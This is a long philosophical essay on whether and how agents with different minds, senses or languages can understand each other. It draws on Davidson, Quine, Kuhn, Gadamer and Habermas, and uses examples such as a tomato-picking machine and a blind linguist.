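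Daniel Immerman answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that people often know of gaps that block this argument. For example, Roman and Columba might know that someone has stolen every boat with a mast between 100 and 300 cm. Bozdag and Roy (2025) accept that the infinite series fails in the sailboat case, even for ideal reasoners, but argue that Lewis's account still explains why the mast's height is public. Richmond Thomason observes that Lederman focuses on practical decisions rather than the common ground of conversations.

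Whether or not common knowledge is possible, Lederman gives a plausible account of how people manage without it. Roman should press the button if he knows that Columba will press hers, and he can know this from experience. People usually do their part when it is obvious what would be best for everyone, as when they pass soup to a neighbour without dropping it. But someone who meets an unfamiliar kind of mind has little such experience, and will have to look for evidence of understanding in the exchange itself.

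### How people show that they have understood

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use "grounding" to mean the process of establishing that someone has understood. The parties try to reach a mutual belief that the hearer has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Someone taking down a telephone number needs every digit, while someone listening to gossip may need only the outline. This standard allows for imperfect understanding, but it still refers to mutual belief, so it does not by itself remove the series of beliefs about beliefs.

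In a recorded conversation that Clark and Brennan discuss, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, but stumbles over the last word. She asks, "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". She repeats only the phrase she is unsure of, so Alan can tell that she followed the rest and can repair the question with one word. A hearer might also not notice that someone has spoken, or hear the words without understanding what the speaker means, and each problem needs a different repair.

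Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence of understanding rather than just waiting for signs of trouble. An acknowledgement such as "uh huh" is weak evidence, because it shows only that the hearer thinks she has understood. Ava learned little more than that from Mia's "Noted". A relevant reply is better evidence, and an irrelevant one can expose a mistake. In a Marx Brothers routine, a woman asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he warns her that he is ticklish. She then asks where he lives. Speakers also watch whether their listeners keep paying attention or start to look puzzled.

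If every confirmation needed its own confirmation, speakers would face the same problem as the generals. Clark and Brennan answer that a relevant reply both shows understanding and moves the conversation forward. In one of their examples, someone reads out part of a book's identification number, the listener repeats it, the reader says "yes", and the listener thanks him, which nobody has to confirm. Some doubt may remain, but it usually matters less than it does to the generals.

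Relevant replies can still be misleading. Smith and Jones could go on exchanging sensible remarks about the stockbroker before either noticed the misunderstanding.

### When one agent cannot represent the other's beliefs about it

People also have trouble with many levels of belief. Lederman cites studies in which participants did little better than chance at remembering reports of six nested attitudes. But most people can manage the two or three levels that Ann needs in the simpler stories. The picking machine cannot manage any, because it has no beliefs about how the gardener reads its display.

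An engineer could give the machine a button for the gardener to press when she has seen the display, and program it to repeat "ripe" until she presses it. The machine would respond to a missing acknowledgement, much as a speaker does, without representing her beliefs. It could also repeat the signal if she left the tomato on the plant. But it could not tell whether she had misread "ripe" or had understood it and disagreed. For that, it would have to represent how she interprets its signals. Otherwise, it might deliver its signals reliably but could not work out which ones needed explaining.

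Higher levels matter only if the other agent uses them. Bob misunderstands Ann because he interprets her words according to what he thinks she believes. If he always took "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight" to mean the film that was actually showing, Ann would only need to know that he had seen the correction. Two simple agents may therefore need fewer levels to understand each other than two people do. A simple agent may have the most trouble with a partner who tries to allow for its point of view.

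### When an event is public to only one of them

Lewis's solution works only if the agents share what he called "rationality, inductive standards and background information". The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, whose account is also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, explicitly requires normal senses, normal reasoning and the necessary concepts. Agents with different architectures may not meet these conditions. When a tomato turns red in front of two gardeners, both can see the change and see each other looking. The picking machine is just as close but cannot detect the change.

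Even people with similar eyes can look at the same thing without it becoming common ground between them. *Dissecting Common Ground* (Koschmann, Goodwin and colleagues, 2001) examines Clark and Marshall's model of how people repair references, using a case from a teaching hospital's operating room. The case involves learning to recognise the relevant structures during endoscopic surgery. A surgeon who points to a structure cannot assume that a student sees which one she means, even though they are in the same room.

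Agents can also perceive the same event but take it as evidence of different things. Levinson and Toni report in *Key Issues and Future Directions* that people usually leave no more than 200 milliseconds between conversational turns, and that a delay of 600 milliseconds or more starts to suggest that the listener has a problem. A robot that always took a full second to answer would therefore seem puzzled even when it had understood. Its human partner might rephrase a clear question, and the robot might mistake the rephrasing for a new question. Levinson and Toni add that a robot would have to follow a person's gaze to know which bottle she means by "this".

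The agents can get around some of these differences by choosing signals that both can detect, such as a light for a person who cannot hear a bell. But each must also know that the other can detect the signal, and know what the other will conclude from it. The person talking to the robot has to learn that its pauses mean nothing. She can rely on it to understand her only if it also knows how she interprets its pauses, or if its designers have made it say when it is confused.

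## How much agreement interpretation presupposes

An interpreter who shares no language with anyone on the other side has only their behaviour to go on. He can't ask for an explanation, as someone puzzled by a robot's pauses can ask its designers. Before he can treat the behaviour as evidence of what they mean, he has to assume something about their minds. Philosophers have tried to work out how much he must assume by imagining an interpreter who starts from scratch.

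### Rabbits and rival manuals

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate a language unrelated to any he knows, a task Quine called radical translation. A rabbit runs past, and a local woman says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in different situations and noting when people assent.

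The test can mislead the linguist, because the speakers know things he doesn't. The woman may assent when no rabbit is in sight because she has noticed a kind of fly that lives only around rabbits. If the linguist has never heard of the fly, he will think his guess was wrong.

Suppose he learns to allow for such cases, and finds that people assent to "Gavagai?" just when they have reason to think a rabbit is there. He still cannot tell what the word refers to, because wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. To point twice and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, he needs the local expression for "is the same as", which he could equally well translate as "is part of the same animal as". People will give the same answers on either translation. Any further test requires him to translate more words, and he can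 adjust those translations too.

Quine concluded that linguists could write translation manuals that conflict with each other but all fit everything the speakers say or would say. He held that no further fact makes one of these manuals the right one. If so, even two human communities have no single correct mapping between their words.

Davidson (2001) accepts this thesis in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* but finds it no more worrying than the choice between scales of measurement. A Celsius thermometer reads 20 when a Fahrenheit one reads 68, and both are correct because the facts about temperature lie in what the two scales have in common. Similarly, two manuals can both be correct if they preserve the same pattern in what people say and do. This removes much of the worry about finished manuals, but an interpreter still has to find that pattern.

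### Solving for belief and meaning together

Davidson called his own version of the problem radical interpretation. His interpreter can tell that a speaker holds a sentence true, but does not know what the sentence means. The speaker holds it true partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes. The interpreter could work out the meaning from her beliefs, or her beliefs from the meaning, but at the start he knows neither.

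People solve small versions of this problem all the time. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives the example of a friend who watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but differ in where the smaller one stands. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he is more likely to be using "yawl" differently than to have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. His listener assumes that he believes what anyone could see, and reinterprets the word.

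A radical interpreter has to interpret a whole language at once. Davidson argues that the interpreter can begin only by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true, as far as the interpreter can judge. Under this principle of charity, the interpreter matches each sentence with a condition that seems to the interpreter to be met when the speaker takes the sentence to be true.

Assuming that a speaker's sentences are true does not narrow the possible interpretations enough. Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, asks why an interpreter should match the Spanish "La nieve es blanca" with "snow is white" rather than "grass is green", since both are true. Part of the answer is that speakers say some things only in particular surroundings. If they use "nieve" when snow is falling, the interpreter has a reason to connect the word with snow, and he must then give it the same role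 in every other sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, the interpreter uses his first guesses about meaning to identify more of the speaker's beliefs, uses those beliefs to correct the guesses, and continues until the meanings and beliefs fit together. He relies on charity throughout, though he may give up any particular guess.

In his later essays, Davidson divides charity into two principles. Under the principle of coherence, the interpreter looks for a degree of logical consistency in the speaker's thoughts. Under the principle of correspondence, he assumes the speaker is responding to the same features of the world that he would respond to in similar circumstances. Only the principle of correspondence depends on the interpreter's senses.

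Davidson holds that interpretation requires charity. In his view, someone cannot have even a false belief about a cat without many other beliefs, for example about what animals are and how physical objects persist. An interpreter who took a speaker to be wrong about all of that would have no reason to think her mistake was about cats. Davidson concludes that we must count others right "in most matters" if we want to understand them.

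The argument supports only a weaker claim, that each mistake needs a background of true beliefs about the same subject. But a community could be right about rabbits, rivers and food, and wrong about the stars, the gods and the causes of every disease. Its true beliefs would give an interpreter plenty to work with, but it is unclear how to count beliefs to decide whether these people are right in most matters.

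### Two creatures and one object

To use the principle of correspondence, an interpreter has to identify what a speaker is responding to, which is hard because there is more than one candidate. When a dog salivates at a bell, we say that it responds to the bell. But it would also salivate if something else made the air near its ears vibrate in the same way, or stimulated the same nerves. Davidson asks why we should not say that the dog responds to the vibrations, or that a child who says "table" is responding to patterns of light on the retina.

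Davidson argues that we group things much as the child does. The child finds tables similar, and so do we. We also find the child's utterances of "table" similar. If we draw one line from the child towards the cause of the child's word, and another from ourselves towards the cause of our response, the lines cross at the table. A third line connects us with the child. Davidson calls this triangulation.

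He further claims that without a second creature, nothing would determine what the first is responding to. This seems too strong, since a solitary animal that walks around a table and ducks under it appears to be responding to the table and not to its own nerves. He also claims that the triangle gives rise to thought only when both creatures notice each other's reactions and communicate. He argues that they cannot otherwise grasp the difference between what is so and what merely seems so, and that nobody can have beliefs without grasping it. A sunflower that turns towards a lamp has in some sense made a mistake, but it cannot think that it has, so by this standard neither the sunflower nor the picking machine has beliefs.

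An interpreter can use the triangle without accepting these claims. He can look for a cause that he and the speaker both react to, and take her to be talking about that. This makes Davidson's method more useful than Quine's for agents with different senses. Quine described the linguist's evidence in terms of how speakers' senses are stimulated, and stimulation of the eye doesn't resemble stimulation of the fingertips. On Davidson's account, someone who sees a tomato and someone who squeezes it can be responding to the same thing.

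Two speakers do not need to share a language to understand each other. Davidson imagines a world with only two speakers, one of Sherpa and one of English, whose vocal cords cannot make the same sounds. He knows of no argument that they could not communicate. But he requires that they naturally group things in similar ways, so each must be "enough like" the other. How alike they must be seems to depend on the subject. If one person sees a tomato and the other squeezes it, they can easily agree on which object they mean, but one may be reacting to its colour and the other to its firmness.

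### The argument against a wholly different scheme

Some writers have thought that human groups already differ far more deeply than this. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that the Hopi language embodies a metaphysics that English cannot match, and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists in different traditions live in different worlds. On such views, each group has its own conceptual scheme, a system of concepts through which its members make sense of experience. Davidson argues that the idea of a scheme wholly different from our own makes no sense:

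1. Having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language, and people whose languages translate into each other can share a scheme. People with a wholly different scheme would therefore speak a language of which we could translate no significant part.
2. To recognise something as a language without translating it, we would need some other test. Those who believe in such schemes suggest that a language organises the world or experience, or that it fits them.
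3. Nobody can organise a thing that has no parts. Someone can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but would be bewildered if told to organise the closet itself and leave its contents alone. If two languages organise the same objects, we can translate at least some of one into the other.
4. For a theory to fit all possible evidence is simply for it to be true. A wholly different scheme would therefore be largely true but untranslatable.
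5. We do not understand truth in a language independently of translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to imply, for each of its sentences, a statement such as "'La nieve es blanca' is true if and only if snow is white", in which the second half translates the first.
6. So we have no clear idea of a language that is true but untranslatable, and no clear idea of a wholly different scheme.

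Goldberg notes that a language might relate to the world in ways other than organising or fitting it, so the list in step 2 may be incomplete. Step 5 is also open to doubt. Tarski's requirement specifies how to state when a foreign sentence is true, provided we can translate it. It does not obviously follow that a sentence must be translatable to be true.

Davidson then considers languages that we can translate only in part. We can make sense of a local failure of translation because we can use the sentences we understand to locate it. But an interpreter who relies on charity will always find much agreement. When he finds a difference, no evidence can force him to attribute it to the speakers' concepts rather than their beliefs. If so, there may be no final answer to whether the gardener is wrong about the soft green tomato or means something else by "ripe". Davidson concludes that we could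 never have grounds for thinking that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours.

Even if that is true, such concepts might exist without our being able to recognise them. Goldberg finds the premise that would rule this out in Davidson's other writings, where Davidson holds that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker means. If that is right, there is no meaning that every interpreter would miss.

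Children learn to speak from what they can observe, which makes the premise attractive, but they learn from people with senses and brains like their own. Their example suggests that each language could be understood by some interpreter, not that we could understand every language. In a passage that Goldberg quotes, Davidson himself limits meaning to what "an adequately equipped person" can learn and observe, and we might not be adequately equipped for every language.

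Davidson considers a case in which we could translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He replies that if a Saturnian told us he was translating Plutonian, we would start to wonder whether we had understood him. We might at first, but if our translations of everything else he said had worked for years, it would be strange to give them up over this one remark.

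### Adults among nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued against Davidson by imagining people with a permanent mental age of nine. As *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) presents the argument, these people can never understand some truths because they cannot acquire the necessary concepts. There could also be beings whose minds surpass ours by as much as ours surpass theirs, and who understand truths that we never could. If one of the people with a mental age of nine used Davidson's argument to show that nobody had concepts radically different from theirs, they would be wrong, and it is hard to see why the argument should be reliable when we use it.

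Edward objects that Nagel explains why Davidson's conclusion is counterintuitive but does not answer the reasons for it, and never discusses the appeal to Tarski. Edward also thinks Davidson could accept that the superior beings exist. In a comparable case, a child who can play chess asks why a player has resigned and is told that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. The players explain how in words the child knows, but the explanation is too long for the child to follow. Similarly, the superior beings' sentences might all translate into English, even if no English speaker could understand the result.

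This reply may work if their thoughts are just too long or complicated for us, but it does not help with Nagel's main case, in which the nine-year-olds lack the concepts. A translation that nobody understands also does little for an interpreter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson spoke of interpretation instead of translation partly because someone can translate a sentence into a language he does not understand.

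Nagel's example also shows how an interpreter could recognise concepts that he lacks. A nine-year-old can talk to adults about dinner and the weather, and can tell that they mean something by "mortgage" or "integral", because adults use these words consistently among themselves and act on what they say. Adults can understand nearly everything the child says. Davidson sets aside cases in which translation works better in one direction than the other, but Nagel's beings would be such a case. They might understand us well while we understood only some of what they said. We could reach a mutual understanding with them about dinner, but not about everything they think.

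### Explicable error instead of truth

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity as an alternative to charity. An interpreter who follows it assumes that the speaker's beliefs and desires are connected with each other and with the world in much the way his own are. He attributes to her the attitudes he would expect to have in her circumstances, rather than trying to make her beliefs as true as possible.

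Suppose a woman sees an oar in water for the first time and describes it with a word she otherwise uses for bent things. An interpreter who only wanted to make her beliefs true might decide that the word means "bent-looking". If he follows the principle of humanity, he can take it to mean "bent" and conclude that she is wrong, because he would have made the same mistake. He would also be suspicious of a translation on which people without microscopes held mostly correct beliefs about bacteria. The more true beliefs about bacteria the translation attributed to them, the harder it would be to explain how they acquired those beliefs.

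Davidson's principle of charity and Grandy's principle are closer than they first appear. Davidson allowed for "explicable error" in 1974. Goldberg summarises the later version of charity as the assumption that, in basic cases, a speaker believes roughly what we would believe in her position. This is nearly Grandy's principle, but it covers only cases where her utterances vary with things we can observe around her. The main difference is that an interpreter who follows Grandy needs no special reason to attribute a false belief to a speaker whose evidence would have misled anyone.

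### Learning what one cannot translate

Kuhn rejected the assumption that understanding a language requires translating it. He often came across passages in old scientific texts that seemed to make no sense. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he explains that this was usually because he was reading old words in their modern senses. For example, the word translated as "motion" in Aristotle's physics covers every change from one state to another, not just changes of place.

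Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend described such theories as incommensurable. They took the word from mathematics, where it applies to lengths with no common measure, such as the side and diagonal of a square. In Kuhn's sense, two theories are incommensurable if they cannot both be fully translated into a single language.

Davidson pointed out that Kuhn describes the older science very well in modern English. In reply, Kuhn distinguished translating a language from learning it, a distinction Melogno (2020) dates to 1983. A translator in the strict sense replaces each sentence with one from another language that is true in the same cases. Kuhn argues that Quine's linguist is really learning a language. If he succeeds, he will be bilingual but may still be unable to translate what he has learned into his first language. Kuhn thinks there is often no good translation manual, whereas Quine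 thought there were many equally good ones.

Physics students learn the words "force", "mass" and "weight" in this way. Their teachers rarely define these terms, but show examples of forces, such as a stretched spring or the effort of a muscle, and correct the students' intuitions. To a child, as to Aristotle, a thrown stone is clearly in forced motion and a falling stone is not, but for Newton both are forced. Students also learn that force equals mass times acceleration, which describes how bodies move and helps to fix what "mass" means. So they acquire beliefs and meanings together, much as Davidson's interpreter does, but without having to find equivalents in the language they already speak.

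Wang (2002) argues in *Taxonomy, truth-value gaps and incommensurability* that one weakness of this account is that Kuhn's notion of untranslatability is ill defined. *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* argues that people can compare two theories without being able to translate one into the other, because the theories may still refer to some of the same things.

If Kuhn is right, translatability is a poor test of whether something is a language. But he gives little support to the idea of a wholly different conceptual scheme. In his account, students must have words for physical objects and their positions in space and time before they can learn what "force" means. He also expects different vocabularies to largely overlap.

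### Starting with different senses

Suppose a linguist who has been blind from birth visits the gardener, and neither knows the other's language. The gardener calls the tomatoes she picks "moro" and denies that the ones she leaves are "moro". The linguist squeezes them and finds that the ones she picks are soft. If he applies the principle of charity, he can begin at once by taking "moro" to mean "soft" or "ripe". The linguist and the gardener judge by different properties, but they handle the same tomatoes and sort them in the same way.

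Then she denies that a soft green tomato is "moro". If the linguist insists on making her beliefs true, he has to find another meaning for the word, and nothing he can feel will suggest one. The principle of humanity gives him another option, but he has to ask what someone with her evidence would believe. If he imagines himself in her place with his own senses, he will expect her to notice that the tomato is soft. He can learn something about her evidence from her successes and failures. For instance, she can sort tomatoes from across the greenhouse without touching them, but not in the dark. He can then suppose that she relies on a sense he lacks, and that this variety of tomato misled her.

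Her word for "red" is harder. She uses it for tomatoes, bricks and blood, which share nothing relevant that he can detect, so he can't start from the principle of correspondence. He can still establish that the word stands for something real if other sighted people apply it to the same things without consulting her. He can then learn it as Kuhn's students learn "force", from examples and from its connections with other words. A device that sounds a tone when it detects red light would let him check his use of the word against the things themselves. He might still not know what red looks like, but he could use the word correctly and catch her mistakes.

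He could not have done any of this without the tomatoes, which both of them could detect. An interpreter can begin only if he and the speaker both respond to some of the same objects or events and sort them in roughly the same way. He must be able to tell when she assents and when she dissents, and her answers must be reasonably consistent. He must also assume that most of her beliefs about these shared things are true. This is much less than agreement on most matters, and once he has started, he may find that she is wrong about nearly everything else, provided he can explain how she came to be wrong.

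For the understanding to become mutual, the gardener has to interpret him with the same kind of charity. When he calls the green tomato ripe, she needs to consider that he may have learned something by touch, rather than conclude that he has misunderstood the word.

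## Whether understanding must end in agreement

Suppose the gardener works out that the blind linguist judges tomatoes by touch, and that he means "ready to eat" when he calls the soft green one ripe. If she still thinks he is wrong, it seems natural to say she understands him and disagrees. But the German philosophers Hans-Georg Gadamer and Jürgen Habermas both tie understanding so closely to agreement that this description needs a defence.

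### The case for agreement

According to Gadamer's *Truth and Method* (first published in German in 1960), understanding what a person says means coming to an understanding about the subject matter, not getting inside the person and reliving his experiences. If the gardener treated the linguist's remark only as a clue to his state of mind, she would no longer be taking it as a remark about a tomato.

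According to Lazurca (2022), in *Modelling Speech and Speakers*, Gadamer holds that every assertion answers a question, and that nobody can understand a question without asking it themselves. So the gardener has to ask herself whether a tomato could be ripe without turning red, and while she is asking, she cannot treat her old opinion as settled. In a successful conversation, both people change and come to share a view of the subject. Gadamer calls this a "fusion of horizons", where a horizon is everything a person can see from where they stand.

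In *On the Pragmatics of Communication*, Habermas (1998) holds that "we understand a speech act when we know what makes it acceptable." For example, to understand someone who predicts that rain will spoil the holiday, a hearer has to know what would make the prediction true and what could give the speaker convincing reasons for it.

The same applies to requests. A professor asks a student in her seminar for a glass of water. He could object that she has no right to treat him like an employee, that she only wants to embarrass him, or that the nearest tap is too far away. Habermas thinks that hearers can challenge any sincere attempt at communication in these three ways, by questioning whether it is appropriate, whether the speaker is truthful, and whether what she says or assumes is true. A student who had no idea what would count as an objection would not fully understand the request.

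This supports a strong argument for agreement. To know which reasons would make a claim acceptable, a hearer must tell reasons from irrelevant remarks, and he can only do that by relying on his own sense of what counts in favour of what. So he has already begun to judge the claim by the time he understands it.

### Judging a claim without accepting it

A hearer who judges a claim may still reject it. Habermas says that the hearer first understands an utterance, then answers "yes" or "no", and then acts on that answer. In a 1996 essay, he also distinguishes agreement from a weaker kind of mutual understanding. People agree in the strict sense only if they accept a claim for the same reasons. For the weaker kind, if someone says, "I will sign the contract tomorrow in Tokyo", her hearer only has to see that she has reasons that are good from her own point of view. Mia could understand Ava's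 decision to quit her job in this way.

Habermas applies the weaker standard to announcements and simple commands, but holds that someone who makes an assertion wants the hearer to accept it for the same reasons the speaker does. However, the hearer can understand the assertion without accepting it for those reasons.

Gadamer's position is less clear, because he calls understanding "primarily, agreement". As Lazurca reads him, two people must agree on what is at issue to reach an understanding. They could agree on that and still give different answers. Gadamer also says that an interpreter who starts to question one of his own prejudices does not simply drop it and accept the other person's view. *Understanding Differently*, in the magazine First Things, quotes his remark that "we understand in a different way, if we understand at all". He was writing about how each age reads the texts it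 inherits. If every age understands a text differently, understanding it can't require every reader to reach the same conclusion.

Critics object that Gadamer has interpreters turn the other person into a copy of themselves. According to Lazurca, Gadamer considered this the most serious objection to his philosophy. In *Truth and Method*, he asks readers to become aware of their own bias so that they can see how a text differs from what they expected. Vandenabeele (2012), in *Why Share a Language or Tradition?*, finds this inadequate and argues that communication involves more than openness or a fusion of horizons. People can profess openness without changing anything in practice.

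### Verbal disputes and verbal agreements

Agreement in belief and understanding can occur together or separately, as these examples show:

| | They agree about the matter | They disagree about the matter |
|---|---|---|
| They understand each other | Two doctors look at an X-ray and both say that the arm is broken. | Two jurors argue over whether the defendant fired the gun, and each knows what the other is claiming. |
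| They misunderstand each other | People argue over whether a man "goes round" a squirrel, although they agree about how both of them moved. | Two parents both say that their son should be home "early", but one means by eight and the other means by midnight. |

The dispute in the squirrel case is merely verbal, and so is the parents' agreement. This kind of agreement may do more harm than a verbal dispute, because nothing prompts the parents to check what they meant until their son comes home at eleven.

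Chalmers offers a test for verbal disputes. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a disagreement they can state without it, whose resolution would help settle the original question. If they find one, the dispute is not merely verbal. The gardener and the linguist could stop saying "ripe" and ask whether the green tomato would taste good tonight. If she says no and he says yes, they really disagree. The parents could expose their false agreement the same way, by giving a time instead of saying "early".

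Chalmers allows an exception for people whose language is too limited to restate the disagreement, and this exception matters for very different minds. The picking machine can display only the word "ripe", so if the gardener bans that word, it can display nothing. She cannot conclude from the blank display that their dispute was merely verbal. The fewer ways two agents have to express themselves, the harder it is to tell whether they disagree or misunderstand each other.

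People can also have a real dispute without differing in belief. A juror who thinks the defendant is guilty might argue for acquittal to test the prosecution's case. Miller (2023), in *Merely Verbal Disputes and Common Ground*, argues that an account based on common ground explains such cases better than one based on belief. This is plausible, since common ground in Stalnaker's sense need not match what people believe.

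The table covers one matter at a time. The two jurors disagree about who fired the gun, but they agree that there was a gun, that somebody fired it and that a trial is taking place. Their case shows that two people can understand a particular claim without agreeing about it. Because they agree on these other matters, it does not refute Davidson's claim that interpreters must find a speaker right about many things.

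### Stating an opponent's view

Suppose an economist who opposes rent control sets out the case for it, and the leader of a tenants' group tells him that she could not have put it better. He seems to understand her view without sharing it.

Her approval does not prove that he understands her view. He might have memorised one of her leaflets and be stuck when asked something it did not cover, such as whether she would still want rent control if half the flats in the city were empty. They might also agree only in words. If he says that she wants "fair rents", she may approve because she means rents that tenants can afford, while he means rents that cover the landlord's costs. To rule this out, he would have to apply her view to new cases and get the answers she would give.

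If he can do that, his disagreement doesn't have to mean that he has missed the force of her reasons, though a defender of agreement might say that they would otherwise have convinced him. Suppose he used to campaign for rent control himself, and changed his mind after reading about its effects on building. He still understands the case for it and remembers why it convinced him, but he now thinks that other considerations outweigh it.

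Habermas is still right that the economist needs some grasp of what counts as a reason for her. He has to see why the threat of losing a home would count in favour of a policy, which is easy for him because he needs a home too. An agent that needed no shelter would have to learn how much homes matter to people, and might misjudge cases that nobody had explained to it. But it could correct such mistakes without needing a home itself.

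### Agreement before the conversation

Two people may need some agreement before a conversation starts, even if they do not need to agree by the end. Gadamer wrote that every conversation presupposes a common language, or rather creates one. Davidson objected that people need shared objects, not a shared language. In *The Problem of Sharing Language*, Ballnat (2014) argues that the two philosophers differ mainly over what a language is. Davidson was attacking the idea that speakers communicate by applying a finished set of rules learned in advance. Gadamer rejected that idea too, but he also thought that a language carries a tradition and gives its speakers a common world.

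Lazurca thinks Davidson and Gadamer still have a real disagreement about when people need to agree. For Davidson, speaker and hearer only have to interpret the speaker's words in the same way once she has spoken. They need not have used words alike before, or do so again. Lazurca argues that even the shared beliefs Davidson requires develop through interaction. Gadamer, by contrast, holds that people can misunderstand each other only against a background of existing agreement.

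Lazurca finds two kinds of prior agreement in Gadamer. *Einverständnis* is the agreement among speakers of one language about what words mean and much of what they discuss. *Einverständnis* cannot explain how someone learns a foreign language, because the learner does not yet share that agreement with its speakers. Gadamer therefore also needs *Übereinkunft*, a deeper agreement that consists in taking part in shared practices and makes human community possible.

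If Gadamer is right, agents with very different lives would have serious difficulty understanding each other. A person and an intelligent octopus, for example, would share no tradition and few practices. But infants have not joined any human practices when they start to learn a language. Gadamer could reply that infants already have what they need to join in. What they have seems more like a similarity to adults, such as an interest in faces and a tendency to notice the same things, than an agreement with them. Davidson also requires this kind of similarity. Perhaps two unlike agents could begin with a simple joint activity, such as sorting tomatoes, and develop shared practices from there.

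### Whether demanding more agreement reveals more difference

Lazurca argues that the more agreement a theory requires between speakers, the more conceptual difference an interpreter who follows it can recognise. Davidson's theory does not require speakers to share a language, so on this view it leaves less room for unfamiliar ways of thinking than theories that do.

Lazurca's argument uses two imaginary interpreters, Donald, who follows Davidson, and Hans, who follows Gadamer. Each hears a sentence with two possible meanings. On the wrong interpretation, the speaker is saying something the interpreter considers true, but on the right one, she is expressing a belief he considers false. Suppose a villager says that whales are "pesk". The interpreter could take the word to mean "sea animal", which would make her right, but it actually means "fish", which makes her wrong.

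Donald can question her further, but Lazurca stipulates that her answers do not settle which meaning is right. Relying only on his own beliefs, he chooses "sea animal" and misunderstands her. Hans assumes that the villagers all use the word the same way, so he can also consult the others. If one of them denied that seals were "pesk", he could probably rule out "sea animal". To make the case harder, Lazurca supposes that everything the others say also fits both meanings.

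Lazurca thinks Hans can still find the right answer. When Hans notices the two possibilities, he realises he had taken his own view of whales for granted, and sets it aside. He also reasons that the villagers are more likely to agree with one another than to agree with both one another and an outsider. So he chooses "fish".

But this comparison of probabilities does not support his choice. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the villagers agree with one another about whales, and a 60 per cent chance that they agree both with one another and with Hans. The first figure is higher, as Lazurca says, but it includes the cases in which they also agree with Hans. The chance that they agree with one another and *disagree* with him is only 30 per cent, so with these numbers "sea animal" is twice as likely as "fish".

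Hans's habit of setting aside his own view would also mislead him in other cases. If the word meant "sea animal", he would hear the same evidence, choose "fish" again, and wrongly conclude that the speakers were mistaken. Donald also has a better option than Lazurca gives him, because Davidson allowed interpreters to attribute errors that they can explain, and people who have only seen whales from a boat could easily take them for fish.

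The earlier part of the argument is more convincing. An interpreter who can assume that the villagers speak alike can combine evidence from all of them, as the blind linguist did when he compared how sighted people used the word for "red". But this requires the villagers to agree with one another, not with the interpreter. The assumption may also be wrong, since Marti and colleagues found that people overestimate how widely others share their meanings.

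### Working together without a shared view

People often cooperate without settling their differences. In a 1989 study of the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described how amateur collectors and professional biologists worked together despite having different aims. Both groups used maps of California with the same outline, but the amateurs' maps showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' showed ecological zones. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects. They are definite enough for different groups to recognise as the same thing, and flexible enough for each group to use in its own way.

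Zaccarini and Masolo, in *Coordination, Semantics and Ontologies*, consider a more extreme case. One person believes in the Greek gods, and another believes that the world is nothing but a series of states of a matrix. They share no language. The first always says "Zeus is in bad mood" before it rains. The second learns to treat these sounds as a sign of rain, as he would a barometer reading, although he would reject everything they mean.

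Zaccarini and Masolo also describe two windows that close in bad weather, connected by a light. When a storm reaches the first window, the window closes and the light comes on. The second window detects the light and closes too, while the sky above it is still clear. They conclude that agents can coordinate without sharing an ontology, which is an account of what kinds of things exist. Sharing an ontology isn't enough either, since two people can accept the same formal theory and apply its terms to different things. Zaccarini and Masolo acknowledge that their models are very simple, and that real cases may depend on higher cognition, if only in the people who design the system and decide what its signals are for.

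These examples show that agents can cooperate without agreeing, but not that they understand each other. The man who expects rain knows what the sounds indicate but has no idea why the speaker makes them. If she explained that Zeus was angry because nobody had made a sacrifice, he would learn nothing. And if the rain stopped following her words, he could not tell whether she had changed her beliefs or her way of speaking.

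In *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, Takahashi (2026) proposes a standard for understanding that falls between cooperation and agreement. In Takahashi's theory, each agent has a world model, which it uses to predict, evaluate and act. One agent understands another when it can work the other's representation into its own world model "without breakdown", revising that model if necessary. Takahashi calls this "processability, not agreement". Two people can understand each other in this sense and still reject each other's conclusions. They can also fail to understand each other despite using the same words, as when one person points out an inconsistency in an institution's rules and a colleague hears an attack on her sincerity.

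A representation usually loses something when another agent takes it up. Takahashi expresses the loss as

I(T; Y) − I(T′; Y),

where Y is what the first agent is trying to estimate, T is its representation, T′ is the second agent's version, and I measures how much information a representation carries about Y. Suppose the gardener sorts tomatoes into four equally common grades of ripeness. Her grade carries two bits of information. If the picking machine records only whether a tomato belongs to the upper two grades or the lower two, its version carries one bit, so the loss is one bit. This doesn't matter if the machine only has to pick the riper half, but it does if the gardener wants to send the least ripe tomatoes to the most distant shops.

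Takahashi presents the formula as a guide for future research. It addresses a weakness in the rest of the definition, because an agent can also process a misreading without breakdown. Jones, for example, misread Smith's remark about the stockbroker but easily fitted it into what he already believed. To understand, an agent must also preserve enough of what the speaker was trying to convey.

### Which agreement is still needed

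An economist and a tenants' leader can understand each other without agreeing about rent control, but they must agree on what each is claiming. Habermas says that, at a minimum, two people must understand an expression "in an identical way". That is too strict if Abreu Zavaleta is right that two people almost never give a sentence exactly the same truth-conditions. The economist's and the leader's interpretations only need to be similar enough for each to recognise what would support or undermine the other's claim.

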